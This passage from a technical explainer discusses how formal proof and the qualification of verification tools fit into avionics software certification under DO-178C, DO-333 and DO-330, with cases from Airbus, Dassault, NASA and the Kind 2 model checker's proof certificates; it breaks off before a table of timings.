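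Testing largely addresses this problem because the tests run the compiler's output. AdaCore points out that engineers who verify this output don't have to trust the compiler itself. A proof about source code doesn't check the compiler's output, so DO-333 requires the applicant to demonstrate property preservation, meaning that what the tool proved about the source code still holds for the executable code.

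One option is to establish trust in the compiler. Moy and Ledinot say that applicants rarely qualify a compiler because of the effort involved, though a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert, may make qualification more practical.

The more usual option is to trace each piece of object code back to the source. Coding rules can ban language features that make tracing difficult, and compiler options can preserve the source's control flow in the object code. Some compiler vendors also supply analyses of how their compiler translates each construct. Level A projects already have to verify any object code that they cannot trace to the source. AdaCore warns that this is not enough to show that properties are preserved, because the applicant must also consider whether the traceable code behaves correctly.

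SPARK allows a third option, because its contracts are executable. Engineers already have to test the software against its higher-level requirements, and they can run those tests once with the contracts compiled into the program as checks. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, the function's result should violate its contract during some test. Moy adds a second run without the contracts, because the binary that will fly does not contain the checks. If both runs produce the same outputs, the checks probably did not affect how the compiler translated the rest of the program.

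This argument is reasonable but weaker than the proof it supports. The proof covers all inputs for the source code, but extending that result to the binary relies partly on tests of a sample. Moy says that a mistranslation would cause a failure "with very high probability" but gives no number. The integration tests could miss a compiler error that affects only a few unusual inputs, just as the endpoint checker missed a dip between two sample points.

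AdaCore considers the resulting confidence sufficient, although its guide describes property preservation as "an open topic". Brown and colleagues were less worried, and compared it with the existing practice of measuring coverage on the source code to judge tests of the binary. The comparison is fair but limited, because in that practice the tests still run on the binary, which gives some protection that a source-level proof doesn't.

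### What replaces structural coverage

Structural coverage is meaningless for a proof, which executes nothing and considers every path through the code. (Structural coverage says little about tests of a neural network either, since a single input typically runs almost every line.)

Structural coverage analysis can also expose missing requirements and code that should not be there. A proof that the code satisfies its requirements exposes neither. For example, if a programmer had left debugging code in the flash memory routine, and that code wrote to an unrelated part of memory, a proof of the postcondition alone could still succeed. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage analysis with four conditions.

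The applicant must show complete coverage of each requirement. The proof already covers all paths and data values, so the applicant only has to verify its assumptions. Sometimes one tool can verify the assumptions of another. Urban and Miné describe using Frama-C to prove individual C functions correct, assuming that the program has no invalid pointers, no arithmetic overflows and no two names for the same piece of memory. Astrée then analyses the whole program to establish these properties.

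In SPARK, the proof of a function assumes that every function it calls satisfies its contract. If the tool can't prove one of the called functions, perhaps because it is written in C, engineers can test that function with its contract checked at run time. AdaCore calls this hybrid verification. It makes proof practical in projects where only part of the code suits it, but every proof that relies on the tested function then depends on an assumption supported by testing.

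The set of requirements must also be complete. Every input condition must have a required output, and every output must have specified input conditions. The two cases in the flash memory contract do not overlap and together cover all possible contents of the memory, but the postcondition fixes the value of only one of the five fields in the failure record that the routine fills in. Code that put wrong values in the other four would still satisfy the contract. If the textual requirements did not specify those fields either, the set would be incomplete.

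Moy and Ledinot suggest checking automatically that the cases cover all inputs and that each case mentions every output, then doing a manual review. The manual review matters because both cases mention the failure record, so the automatic check could miss the problem with it. They also concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement in general. An applicant who can't demonstrate completeness has to go back to structural coverage analysis, and so presumably has to write many of the tests the proof was meant to replace.

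The third condition concerns unintended data flow: the applicant has to show that the code's outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements mention. This check would reveal the leftover debugging feature, because the code would write to memory that the design does not list. Tools such as SPARK and Frama-C can do this well, since both have notations for specifying data flow and can compare the specification with the code.

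Finally, the applicant must detect dead code, which was left in by mistake and can never run, and deactivated code, which was included on purpose but should not run in this product. The applicant gets no credit for using formal analysis here, because DO-333, as quoted by Moy and Ledinot, requires "review or analysis (other than formal)".

This exclusion applies even though abstract interpretation can prove that some code is unreachable. A method like interval analysis includes too many possible values, so it will sometimes conclude that a branch might run when it never can. That error is harmless when the claim is that no run-time error occurs, but it leads to a false claim that the program contains no dead code. Moy and Ledinot argue from computability theory that any tool precise enough to be useful for this purpose would miss some dead code, and so would be unsound. The review should be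 smaller than it sounds, because the other three conditions already deal with most of the code that can run but has no requirement behind it.

### Airbus and Dassault-Aviation

Moy, Ledinot and three co-authors give the main public account of how manufacturers have used proof for these objectives. The five include engineers from Airbus, Dassault-Aviation and AdaCore, so this is an insider account, with no independent check on the savings it reports.

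In 2001, a group at Airbus began moving formal verification from research projects to the company's software teams. Its most important application for certification is unit proof, which replaces tests of individual functions against their low-level requirements. Airbus has used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Because DO-178B made no provision for unit proof, Airbus presented it as an alternative method of compliance and worked out the conditions with the authorities.

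Unit proof begins during detailed design, when an engineer writes the low-level requirements as data flow constraints, preconditions and postconditions. After an engineer writes the C code, the proof tool extracts its actual data flow and control flow, and the engineer compares these with the design. The tool then tries to prove that each function satisfies its contract, and the engineer analyses whatever it fails to prove. The process management system can rerun the sequence automatically after a change.

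Airbus combines tools and manual checks to meet the conditions on coverage. The proof tool verifies that each contract specifies some behaviour for every possible input, and engineers then check manually that the contract fixes the value of every output in every case. Someone also reviews the source code independently to find unreachable code. For property preservation, Airbus analyses the compiled object code, including the effects of the compiler options.

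Even with this extra work, Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. They do not quantify the difference. Their explanation is plausible because a code change may require engineers to revise many test cases, whereas they can often simply rerun the proof.

Airbus also uses abstract interpretation to compute upper bounds on execution time and stack use. Urban and Miné name two tools for this, aiT and StackAnalyzer. Both work directly on the binary, so their results don't need a property preservation argument. Brown and colleagues had identified execution time and stack use as properties for which formal analysis could replace tests, but Airbus does not regard these analyses, or its analyses of run-time errors and floating-point accuracy, as an alternative to testing. The analyses are still useful, because tests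 may never trigger the slowest path through a program.

Dassault-Aviation has experimented since 2004 with proofs of robustness, the ability of software to cope with abnormal inputs. It applied them to the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The analysed units average about 50,000 lines of C, generated automatically from a graphical model. The model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold in both normal and abnormal conditions. Most limit the range of an argument to a library function, for example by requiring the argument of a square root to be non-negative.

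Engineers represent abnormal conditions by widening the input intervals. Abstract interpretation then proves about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof with automatic solvers deals with the rest. An expert needs roughly a month to set up the analysis for a project, because some numerical functions need extra assertions before the tool can reach a conclusion. The engineers who verify the model can then repeat the analysis themselves until the algorithms change substantially.

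The manual analysis that this replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to redo it for each release. So Dassault saves no effort on the first release and about one person-month on each later one. But the proof replaced a manual argument, not tests. Dassault had judged tests of these internal assertions costly and inconclusive, and had never run them. Its experience is good evidence that proof can make a laborious analysis less work and more thorough, but weaker evidence that proof can replace tests. The Airbus record is more relevant to that question.

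### Smaller trials and the NASA case studies

Airbus and Dassault are large companies that had the resources to build up expertise over a decade. Dordowsky (2015) tested whether a medium-sized company could do the same in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*. His company, ESG, took a temperature monitoring function from a sensor on a military helicopter. The software was level D, and the German military authority had already accepted it. The function compares two thermometers and reports an error if they disagree too many times in a row.

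The function was simple but difficult to formalise. The contract could not refer to the number of past disagreements, which is an internal variable, so Dordowsky had to add a "ghost" variable that exists only for the proof, and an assertion that it always equals the real one. He could not prove that assertion in the simplest of the functions, so under DO-333 an applicant would have to justify it separately. A similar problem with inputs from other functions meant he could no longer use the notation's built-in check that the cases are complete and do not overlap, and he had to write out the equivalent conditions by hand.

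Some of the other proofs also failed, and he ran out of time before he could explain them all. But the attempt revealed two places where the English specification was misleading, one about how many disagreements the software tolerates and the other about the temperature it reports when they persist. The code was correct in both cases. This fits the view of Brown and colleagues that most software errors now come from requirements, although one small function is not much evidence.

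According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the agency's Langley Research Center commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because it expected applicants to need more guidance than DO-333 provides. The resulting report applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same example, a flight guidance system with two channels. It concentrates on evidence for the verification objectives in section 6 of DO-178C, the objectives on requirements, design, source code and executable code discussed above.

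One high-level requirement is that exactly one lateral mode is active. If a model checker proves this for the detailed mode logic, the proof is evidence that the low-level requirements comply with that high-level requirement. Showing that the source code implements the logic takes a separate analysis.

*Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes Rockwell Collins's earlier trials of formal methods, including on the mode logic of the FCS 5000 flight control system and the microcode of several of the company's processors. The company also worked with the University of Minnesota and NASA to model typical flight guidance mode logic, and verified several hundred properties with a model checker and a theorem prover.

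NASA says that the case studies do not represent a complete certification effort. They show which evidence an applicant could submit, but no authority had to decide whether to grant credit for it. Most of the cases where proof contributed to an approved aircraft, including Airbus's first use of unit proof on the A380 in 2002, predate DO-333.

In February 2017, five years after DO-333 was adopted, Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He blamed the lack of general consensus on how to apply it. By then, AdaCore had discussed its process for SPARK, including the argument for property preservation, with the FAA and EASA. Moy described the authorities as looking favourably on applicants taking this approach, which is encouraging but well short of granting certification credit.

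## When a tool must be qualified, and to which level

An applicant who has justified a method and decided which objectives it will satisfy still has to determine whether the tool that implements it needs qualification. DO-178C requires qualification only when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process in the guidance and nobody verifies the tool's output, so many tools on a project don't need it. For example, a bug finder needs no qualification if engineers still do all the usual reviews and tests, because it hasn't replaced any of them.

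An engineer can check a model checker's counterexample by replaying it, but has no such simple way to check an answer that the property holds. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes this difficulty for CopilotVerifier, which compares C code with the specification behind it. The tool does most of its reasoning through queries to an automatic solver, which human auditors find hard to analyse. Its developers therefore added a setting that displays each proof goal with a description of what it shows. An auditor can then follow the argument down to the solver, but presumably still has to trust the solver's answers. An applicant who relies on "the property holds" will normally have to qualify the tool, unless it also writes out a proof that a simpler program can check.

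According to Cofer, qualification should give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. A tool that replaces a review therefore only has to be as dependable as the review, which may not be very dependable. AdaCore describes qualification as a set of activities that the applicant does on the tool itself instead of checking its output every time.

Like certification credit, qualification applies only to one project. AdaCore recommends calling a vendor's product "qualifiable" because some DO-330 objectives depend on the project that uses it. The vendor can supply a kit of requirements, test reports and instructions, but the tool user bears full responsibility, as *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out. A second project can reuse the evidence without further work on the tool only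 if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are unchanged and it needs no stricter qualification level.

Qualification suits stable products better than research software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verification tool of that name, calls the lack of DO-330 qualification the most significant gap between the tool and certified use. The tool's developers add features quickly, and each release that changes what it can do may need to be qualified again.

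### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sets the tool qualification level (TQL) according to the software level and the possible effects of a tool error, which it classifies by three criteria.

| Criterion | Possible effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software | It inserts an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
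| 2: the tool automates verification, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the software | It fails to detect an error | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool automates verification, and the applicant claims nothing further from it | It fails to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

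The older DO-178B had only "development tools" and "verification tools" (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*). Criterion 1 now covers the development tools, and criteria 2 and 3 split the verification tools between them. Frédéric Pothon is a consultant who, according to AdaCore, co-chaired the tool qualification subgroup of the committee that wrote DO-178C.

The main, and perhaps only, example under criterion 1 is a generator that turns a design model into source code. Qualifying one takes about as much effort as the airborne software itself. Cofer suggests leaving the generator unqualified and instead qualifying, at TQL-5, a tool that verifies its code. That can work, but the verification tool must cover every source code objective the applicant wants to claim, which for complex code usually takes several tools plus manual reviews.

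Most formal analysis tools produce no output that becomes part of the airborne software, so either criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies to them. Pothon gives the example of a checker that compares source code with the project's coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant claims credit only for the objective that the code conforms to the standard. Criterion 2 applies if the credit extends to objectives beyond the data that the tool directly verified.

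He treats the two differently because DO-178C puts software through several verification "filters", so that one can catch what another misses. An applicant who claims the wider credit removes a filter, arguing that the tool is thorough enough to make that filter useless. If the tool misses an error, the remaining filters are less likely to catch it.

Engineers don't find this distinction obvious. Cofer's slide on it quotes an explanation of the problem and adds "WTF?". Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* reuses Cofer's table and changes the comment to "??".

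### One model checker in two uses

Suppose a team is developing the flight guidance system from Cofer's example at software level A. The team uses a model checker to show that the detailed mode logic complies with the high-level requirement that exactly one lateral mode is active. The proof replaces a review in which engineers would have checked the logic against the requirement. The team claims credit for that compliance objective and carries out all other verification as usual. Criterion 3 applies, so the model checker needs TQL-5.

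If the model checker has a bug and misses a sequence of button presses that leaves heading mode and navigation mode both active, programmers will faithfully implement the faulty logic. But other engineers will later test the executable code against the high-level requirements, including the one about lateral modes, and may well find the fault.

In the second use, the applicant argues that the proof makes those tests unnecessary and drops them. The team runs the same version of the tool on the same model and gets the same answer. But the applicant has now used that answer to eliminate a different verification activity, so criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4. The bug also has a much better chance of reaching an aircraft. (The authority might refuse the claim anyway, because a proof about the mode logic does not cover what the compiler did.)

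At level C the model checker would need only TQL-5 in both uses. The table thus allows a level C project to drop tests based on a proof tool's results, even if nobody has examined how the tool was developed. This leniency reflects the lower stakes at level C.

Proofs that replace unit tests are harder to classify. Lawford's own example of criterion 2 is an applicant who proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then says that unit tests are unnecessary. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, agrees that the criterion covers a proof tool when an applicant uses its results to justify eliminating certain tests. On this reading, a source code prover that replaces unit tests needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

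An applicant would be safer planning for TQL-4 until the authority agrees to a less stringent level. The applicant could argue for criterion 3 on the grounds that the proof directly serves the purpose of the unit tests, as DO-333 allows, so the tool has automated one process and eliminated no other. But the prover analysed source code, whereas the tests would have run the binary. The credit therefore extends beyond the data that the tool verified, which is how Pothon describes criterion 2.

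Practitioners also disagree about the boundary between criteria 2 and 3 for other tools. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) puts tools that measure structural coverage under criterion 2, and concludes that large parts of the Rust compiler would have to reach TQL-4 if they were used to measure it. On Pothon's account, a tool that earned credit only for the coverage objective would seem to belong under criterion 3, which would mean much less qualification work.

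Pothon says that an applicant who can't reach TQL-4 may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and limit the credit to the data it verifies, which in the example means keeping the tests. The applicant can also start at TQL-5 and build up a service history. If the tests that follow the proofs never find an error over several projects, the applicant can propose dropping them and offer the record to supplement the TQL-5 evidence. This record is better evidence than Chapman's "as-if sound" record, because the engineers will have kept looking for defects that the tool might have missed.

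### What the levels demand

At TQL-5 the evidence comes from the user, and the applicant needs no data from the tool's developer. The central document is the tool operational requirements (TOR), which state what the tool has to do from the user's point of view. Lawford lists six things that the applicant must establish about the tool and its use:

1. The applicant has determined correctly that the tool needs qualification, and at which level.
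2. The TOR exist, and state how engineers will use the tool and what it will produce.
3. The team has installed the tool properly in the environment where engineers will use it.
4. The tool complies with the TOR.
5. The TOR are sufficient and correct.
6. The tool meets the needs of the software process that relies on it.

He credits Nick Tudor, of the tool company D-RisQ, with counting 14 objectives at TQL-5. The 14 are these six, plus four on dealings with the certification authority, two on quality assurance and two on configuration management.

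For the model checker, the TOR might state that if the mode logic can reach a state that violates the given property, the tool shall report a violation. To test this, an engineer could take a correct model and delete the "deactivate" signal that heading mode sends to navigation mode. Both modes can then be active together, and the tool should report the violation. The engineer would also run models with other faults, and some correct models, on the same kind of workstation the project uses.

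Testing a tool against its TOR has limited value if the TOR are wrong, so DO-330 also requires validating the TOR. An engineer reviews whether they are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, then runs the tool to see whether it meets the needs of the process. The review should catch faulty requirements like those of the bounded model checker described earlier. The Forum for Aeronautical Software issued a paper, *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), to clarify this activity.

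The applicant must also analyse whether the tool's known problems affect the TOR. This objective applies at every qualification level and was not in DO-178B. Pothon concedes that the analysis may be difficult without data from the vendor. For a proof tool, it could be one of the more informative parts of qualification, since a list of past wrong answers shows which parts of the code are prone to error.

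At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the developer must also provide evidence. Cofer says the tool must then satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software. The developer derives tool requirements from the TOR, designs and codes the tool from them, and verifies each step. The TOR may leave out functions the user doesn't need, but the tool requirements must describe everything the tool does. They must also identify how the tool can fail and specify responses meant to prevent wrong output.

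Cofer's description probably fits TQL-1 better than TQL-4. By Tudor's count, TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to the 14 at TQL-5, and most of them follow from the need for proper tool requirements. TQL-4 also requires more detail about the tool's architecture and verification that the tool complies with its requirements. A company that wrote its prover under DO-178-style procedures could meet these objectives without much trouble, but if the prover grew out of a university project over fifteen years, someone would have to write most of the documents after the fact.

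### Why tests cannot establish soundness

Tests against the TOR can't show that a tool is sound, because soundness is a claim about every input and the tests cover only a finite sample of models and properties. DO-178C itself, in a passage that Lawford quotes, says that testing "cannot show the absence of errors." Tests can show that a tool is unsound, since one wrong "verified" result is enough.

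The faulty interval tool discussed earlier subtracts lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, this rule gives [−3, −2] for *x* − 3, which is correct. The rule is correct whenever the second number is a constant, because the two ends of a constant's range are the same. The tool would therefore pass any test suite that subtracted only constants. Any careful tester would also subtract one variable from another and find this bug quickly, but a modern prover has thousands of rules and shortcuts, and some of them only matter in combinations that nobody thought to test.

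Testers also need to know the right answer in advance. This is easy for a small model, or for one in which an engineer has planted a fault. For the large models on which a proof is most valuable, there is often no way to find the answer except by proof, so the tests tend to cover the tool's easier cases.

Passing every test is only weak evidence that a prover makes no rare errors. Suppose a prover wrongly answers "verified" for one in every 10,000 false properties of the kind its users will try. If testers run it on 500 such properties chosen at random, the probability that it gets them all right is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The tests are still useful for finding more frequent errors, since they would almost certainly expose a prover that was wrong one time in 50.

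TQL-4 would make a mistake in the subtraction rule less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The developer would probably have to write the rule down as a requirement or as part of the design, and a reviewer could then notice that it was wrong. A disciplined process likewise reduces mistakes in airborne software without eliminating them.

### How high the bar should be

The committee deliberately kept TQL-5 undemanding. Pothon reports that the committee meant to keep the rigour required of verification tools the same as in DO-178B, so as to "not prevent their use". Its terms of reference, listed in Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), included considering the economic impact of its changes. Cofer continues this policy by warning against stricter qualification requirements for proof tools, although he also wants to keep the high assurance that researchers value.

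The best argument for his position is that the methods a tool replaces are also fallible. Human reviewers get tired and miss things, and a test suite samples only a few cases. Pothon says the committee wanted to encourage automated tools because they are potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. If a prover with an occasional bug still finds more faults than a review would, a rule that prevents its use makes the aircraft less safe.

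Critics can reply that black-box tests, which examine only a tool's inputs and outputs, are weak evidence that a prover works correctly. Pothon himself lends this some support. He says that qualifying a widely used "diff" program, which compares two files, at TQL-5 "will not really increase the confidence in its use", because the qualification activities would probably not find its errors. If so, the same is likely true of a mature prover, where the remaining errors are rarer and stranger.

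More thorough tests exist. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) summarises earlier research on Simulink, a widely used modelling tool, including a method that compares the results of several code generation processes. The method's developers reported 11 new bugs. An applicant could run similar comparisons on a prover and submit the results.

Comparing proof tools with human reviewers also leaves out two differences. Different reviewers make different mistakes, while a bug in a prover produces the same wrong answer for every project that triggers it. And a proof is meant to cover all inputs, so people are more inclined to drop other checks after a proof than after a review.

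Cofer partly agrees with the critics. He writes that there is "clearly a mismatch" between the evidence qualification requires and the right way to establish assurance for formal methods tools, especially development tools. He suggests that DO-333 might one day tailor DO-330 for these tools, which would allow different evidence without necessarily requiring more.

The low requirements seem reasonable where criterion 3 applies, because tests and other reviews still back up the tool. They are harder to justify where the applicant has dropped those tests. For such cases DO-178C requires TQL-4 at levels A and B, but the extra evidence is mostly about how the developer wrote the tool, and relatively little of it directly concerns whether a "verified" answer is true.

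### Two tools that check each other

An applicant might hope to avoid qualification by running two different model checkers on the same problem and accepting a proof only when they agree. If the earlier prover were paired with a second one that had the same error rate and failed independently, both would wrongly answer "verified" for only one false property in 100 million. Would either tool still need qualification?

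Cofer says that when two tools verify each other's output, at least one of them "probably" still needs to be qualified. Lawford notes that a literal reading of DO-330 suggests otherwise, since each tool's output is verified by the other. Pothon rejects that reading because an unqualified tool earns no credit, however many are used ("n x 0 = 0"). If he is right, at least one of two verification tools under criterion 3 would have to be qualified to TQL-5, so the applicant gains nothing over using one tool.

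He sees more benefit under criterion 2. At levels A and B, two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 might replace a single tool at TQL-4. This would help an applicant whose vendor can't or won't hand over development data. At levels C and D, one tool at TQL-5 is already enough.

These are Pothon's own views. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject, could not reach a consensus and dropped it. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method but doesn't specify how much credit to give them, so an applicant would have to agree on that with the authority early. Authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files, though Pothon thinks that in theory one of them should have been qualified.

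The applicant would also have to show that the tools are dissimilar. Pothon's conditions include separate development or a different technical approach, no shared libraries, and protection against one tool altering the other's results. Two tools written in the same programming language might not count as dissimilar, because the same compiler could introduce an error into both. Two model checkers that send their queries to the same solver would clearly be a problem, since a bug in the solver could make both give wrong results.

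Errors can also enter before either tool starts. Lawford describes a toolbox that checks tables of requirements by passing them to two separate provers, PVS and CVC3. In his view, neither prover needs qualification because each checks the other. But both get their input from one data structure inside the toolbox, and if that is wrong, both will give the same wrong answer. He concludes that the toolbox still needs qualification.

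## How formal methods tools have been qualified in practice

Few formal methods tools have gone through qualification, and most of the public accounts come from the people who did the work. Airbus used a qualified solver for the A350, NASA funded simulated qualifications of three tools, and in early 2026 a compiler was qualified for a computer on an ATR regional airliner. Each project had to deal with the fact that tests are weak evidence for a tool whose output is supposed to hold for all inputs.

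### Alt-Ergo on the A350

When Airbus engineers prove a C function with Frama-C, the tool turns the function and its contract into logical statements. To prove a statement, Frama-C passes its negation to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can all be true at once. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the statement has no counterexample. If a bug makes the solver return "unsatisfiable" wrongly, Frama-C reports a false statement as verified.

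Tinelli describes how the French research institute Inria prepared a qualification package for Alt-Ergo, the solver Airbus used on the A350. The package contains 65 pages of French text and inference rules that describe the qualified parts of the solver. Each section states precise requirements, and about 600 tests check the solver against them. The package covers only version 0.94, with every unqualified feature disabled. Preparing it took two or three person-months, during which the developers reviewed all of the code and improved some of it. They would have to redo the package for any later version.

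These requirements go beyond the user-side TOR needed for TQL-5 because they describe the solver's internal rules. A reviewer could therefore spot a mistake like the interval tool's faulty subtraction rule, although the tests still provide little evidence about rare combinations of rules.

Alt-Ergo was also unusually well suited to qualification. It has about 10,000 lines of code that closely follow the formal description of its algorithms, and its developers had proved the core correct in the proof assistant Coq. The major SMT solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised C or C++, and users still find bugs in mature ones. If the effort grew in proportion to the code, a qualification package like Alt-Ergo's would take between 20 and 75 person-months for each version. Tinelli considers traditional qualification infeasible for these solvers.

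### NASA's study of Kind 2

Kind 2 is an open-source model checker from the University of Iowa. It takes a model written in Lustre, a language for systems that read inputs and compute outputs in repeated steps, and tries to prove that a property holds at every step. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the university tried two routes to qualifying Kind 2 in a study for NASA. The final report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), also identifies obstacles to qualifying existing formal methods tools and proposes ways to deal with them.

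The first route was a conventional DO-330 qualification package, built around the Tool Operational Requirements (TOR) and the tests against them. NASA published the case study files to help applicants and authorities. The files are useful as a worked example, but no authority had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The team also included Kind 2 developers Tinelli and Alain Mebsout, whereas an ordinary applicant would have to work from the developers' documentation.

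In slides from the middle of the study, Tinelli explains why such a tool is hard to qualify. Kind 2 is heavily optimised and runs several proof engines concurrently. It also relies on SMT solvers from other groups, so its answers are only as reliable as the solvers' answers. Concurrency probably also makes test results less informative, since two runs on the same model could reach the answer through different engines.

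A developer could try to prove the whole tool correct. Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, mention a model checker for finite-state systems whose developers did this with the proof assistant Isabelle. But this normally takes enormous effort, and any change to the tool means redoing proofs. Mebsout and Tinelli instead accept that their model checker can be wrong, and have it write out a proof of each answer for a simpler program to check.

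### How a proof certificate works

A counterexample is a kind of certificate, because an engineer can replay it and see the violation. A proof certificate is meant to provide similar evidence when the answer is "the property holds". Kind 2 first converts the Lustre model into formulas. *I*(*x*) is true when the system can start in state *x*, *T*(*x*, *x*′) is true when the system can go from state *x* to state *x*′ in one step, and *P*(*x*) is the property.

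This example reuses the counter from the earlier discussion of bounded model checking, in the version that returns to 0 after reaching 9. The property is that the counter never exceeds 100.

- *I*(*x*): *x* = 0
- *T*(*x*, *x*′): *x*′ = 0 if *x* = 9, and *x*′ = *x* + 1 otherwise
- *P*(*x*): *x* ≤ 100

The property *P* is true, but a simple induction on it fails. A counter at 100 satisfies *P*, and one more step takes it to 101. The real counter never reaches 100, but *P* doesn't rule that state out. The model checker has to find a stronger formula *φ* that does, such as *x* ≤ 9.

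The certificate is the pair (*k*, *φ*), where *k* is the number of consecutive good states that the induction step assumes. For *k* = 1 it is valid if three implications hold:

1. Base: *I*(*x*₀) implies *φ*(*x*₀).
2. Step: *φ*(*x*₀) and *T*(*x*₀, *x*₁) together imply *φ*(*x*₁).
3. Implication: *φ*(*x*) implies *P*(*x*).

The counter starts at 0, which is at most 9. From 9 it goes to 0, and from anything lower it goes to at most 9. Any number at most 9 is also at most 100. So every state the counter can reach satisfies *P*. A model checker can take hours to find *φ* on a real design, but someone can check the certificate without knowing how the tool found *φ*.

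For larger *k*, the base case covers the first *k* states, and the step assumes *φ* for *k* states in a row before concluding that the next one satisfies it. The pair (92, *P*) is also a valid certificate for the counter. The counter can exceed 100 only by counting from 10 to 100, which is 91 good states, and no state leads to 10 because 9 goes back to 0. But this certificate is much harder to check, since the work grows with the square of *k*.

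Kind 2's engines produce both kinds of certificate. One engine searches for a *k* at which *P* is *k*-inductive by itself, and another adds conditions until *k* = 1 is enough. Other engines contribute facts about parts of the model, each with its own certificate. To combine certificates, Kind 2 takes the largest *k* and joins all the formulas with "and".

The combined certificate often contains much more than the proof needs. Kind 2 first tries smaller values of *k*. It then discards the parts of *φ* that the solver did not use in its reasoning. Finally, it starts again from *P* alone and adds a part back only when the solver finds a counterexample that the part would exclude. Mebsout and Tinelli report that this shrank *φ* in 42% of their benchmarks, by 74% on average. In one case it removed 236 of 243 parts. It lowered *k* in 11% of the benchmarks, once from 36 to 2.

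### From the certificate to a checked proof

An SMT solver can check each of the three implications by searching for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If it returns "unsatisfiable" for all three, the certificate is valid. The applicant then has to trust the solver instead of Kind 2's proof engines, and the solver may be an even larger program.

The Iowa group therefore uses CVC4, a solver that can write out its own proofs in a format called LFSC. Every step in an LFSC proof must apply a rule from a fixed list, such as the rule that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. The LFSC checker confirms that each step matches its rule. This requires no search, so the checker can be small. In 2016 it had 5,300 lines of C++, plus 444 lines for the rules. The researchers added a rule for *k*-induction, so the checker can confirm the conclusion that *P* holds in every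 reachable state, as well as the three implications behind it.

None of this would reveal a mistake in the conversion from Lustre to formulas. Kind 2 simplifies the model during conversion, for example by removing parts that seem irrelevant to the property. If it removed too much, the proof could be valid for the simplified model but not apply to the original.

To guard against this, Kind 2 compares its own conversion with that of JKind, a Lustre model checker from Rockwell Collins. It builds a combined system that feeds the same inputs to both versions, then tries to prove that they always agree on whether *P* is true. This agreement is an ordinary property, so Kind 2 can produce a second certificate for it.

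The comparison uses dissimilar tools to check each other, and it meets Pothon's conditions fairly well. Different teams wrote the two programs in different languages, with no common code. But JKind was inspired by Kind, the predecessor of Kind 2, and both teams had to interpret the same definition of Lustre. If both misread it in the same way, the two versions will agree despite the error. Among their assumptions, Mebsout and Tinelli list that the tools have no identical defects, and they say that their approach provides evidence for the conversion but no guarantee.

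### What remains trusted

Tinelli lists what a user must trust with and without certificates. The table adapts his lists to cover the complete procedure, including the comparison with JKind.

| Possible source of error | Model checker alone | With checked certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The logic itself | Trusted | Trusted |
| The model and property, as descriptions of the real system | Trusted | Trusted |
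| Conversion of the model to formulas | Trusted | Compared with JKind's |
| Proof algorithms and the code that implements them | Trusted | Checked on every run |
| SMT solvers | Trusted | Checked, apart from gaps in their proofs |
| Compilation and execution of the model checker | Trusted | Matter only if they affect the conversion |
| The certificate checker and its rules | Not used | Trusted |

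Certificates don't address the second row. Kind 2 can produce a valid proof of the wrong property, so the applicant still has to show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the requirement. Someone also has to check that the proof is about the current design, because a valid proof of an earlier version of the model would pass the checker too.

The gaps in the solvers' proofs are a more awkward problem. In 2016, CVC4 could not yet justify every kind of step, and it filled the gaps with a rule called "trust_f", which can derive any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli called this rule unsound and the limitation temporary. cvc5 has since replaced CVC4, but proofs still contain "trust" steps by default, according to *Proof Certificates*, a page of Kind 2's current manual. An option makes the gaps smaller but probably more numerous, and the resulting proofs are orders of magnitude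 larger and take longer to generate and check.

A checker that accepts a trust step is working as designed, so this would not count as a fault in testing. An applicant would have to write TOR that rule out such proofs, or else verify every trusted step in some other way. According to the manual, when Kind 2 has produced only the proof of the property, without the comparison of conversions, the checker prints "success" once instead of three times but returns the same exit code, so a script that checks only the exit code would miss the difference.

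### How often it works and how long it takes

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the procedure on academic models and a smaller number of industrial ones, including railway and aerospace controllers. They used only properties that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. For about 80% of these, the procedure produced a proof that the LFSC checker accepted. The figure dropped to 60% when they also required the comparison with JKind. Most failures came from CVC4's limited ability to produce proofs. The whole procedure took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone.

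The five-minute limit leaves out the models for which a proof is most valuable. Tinelli's slides from the year before include preliminary times for three larger ones, in seconds:

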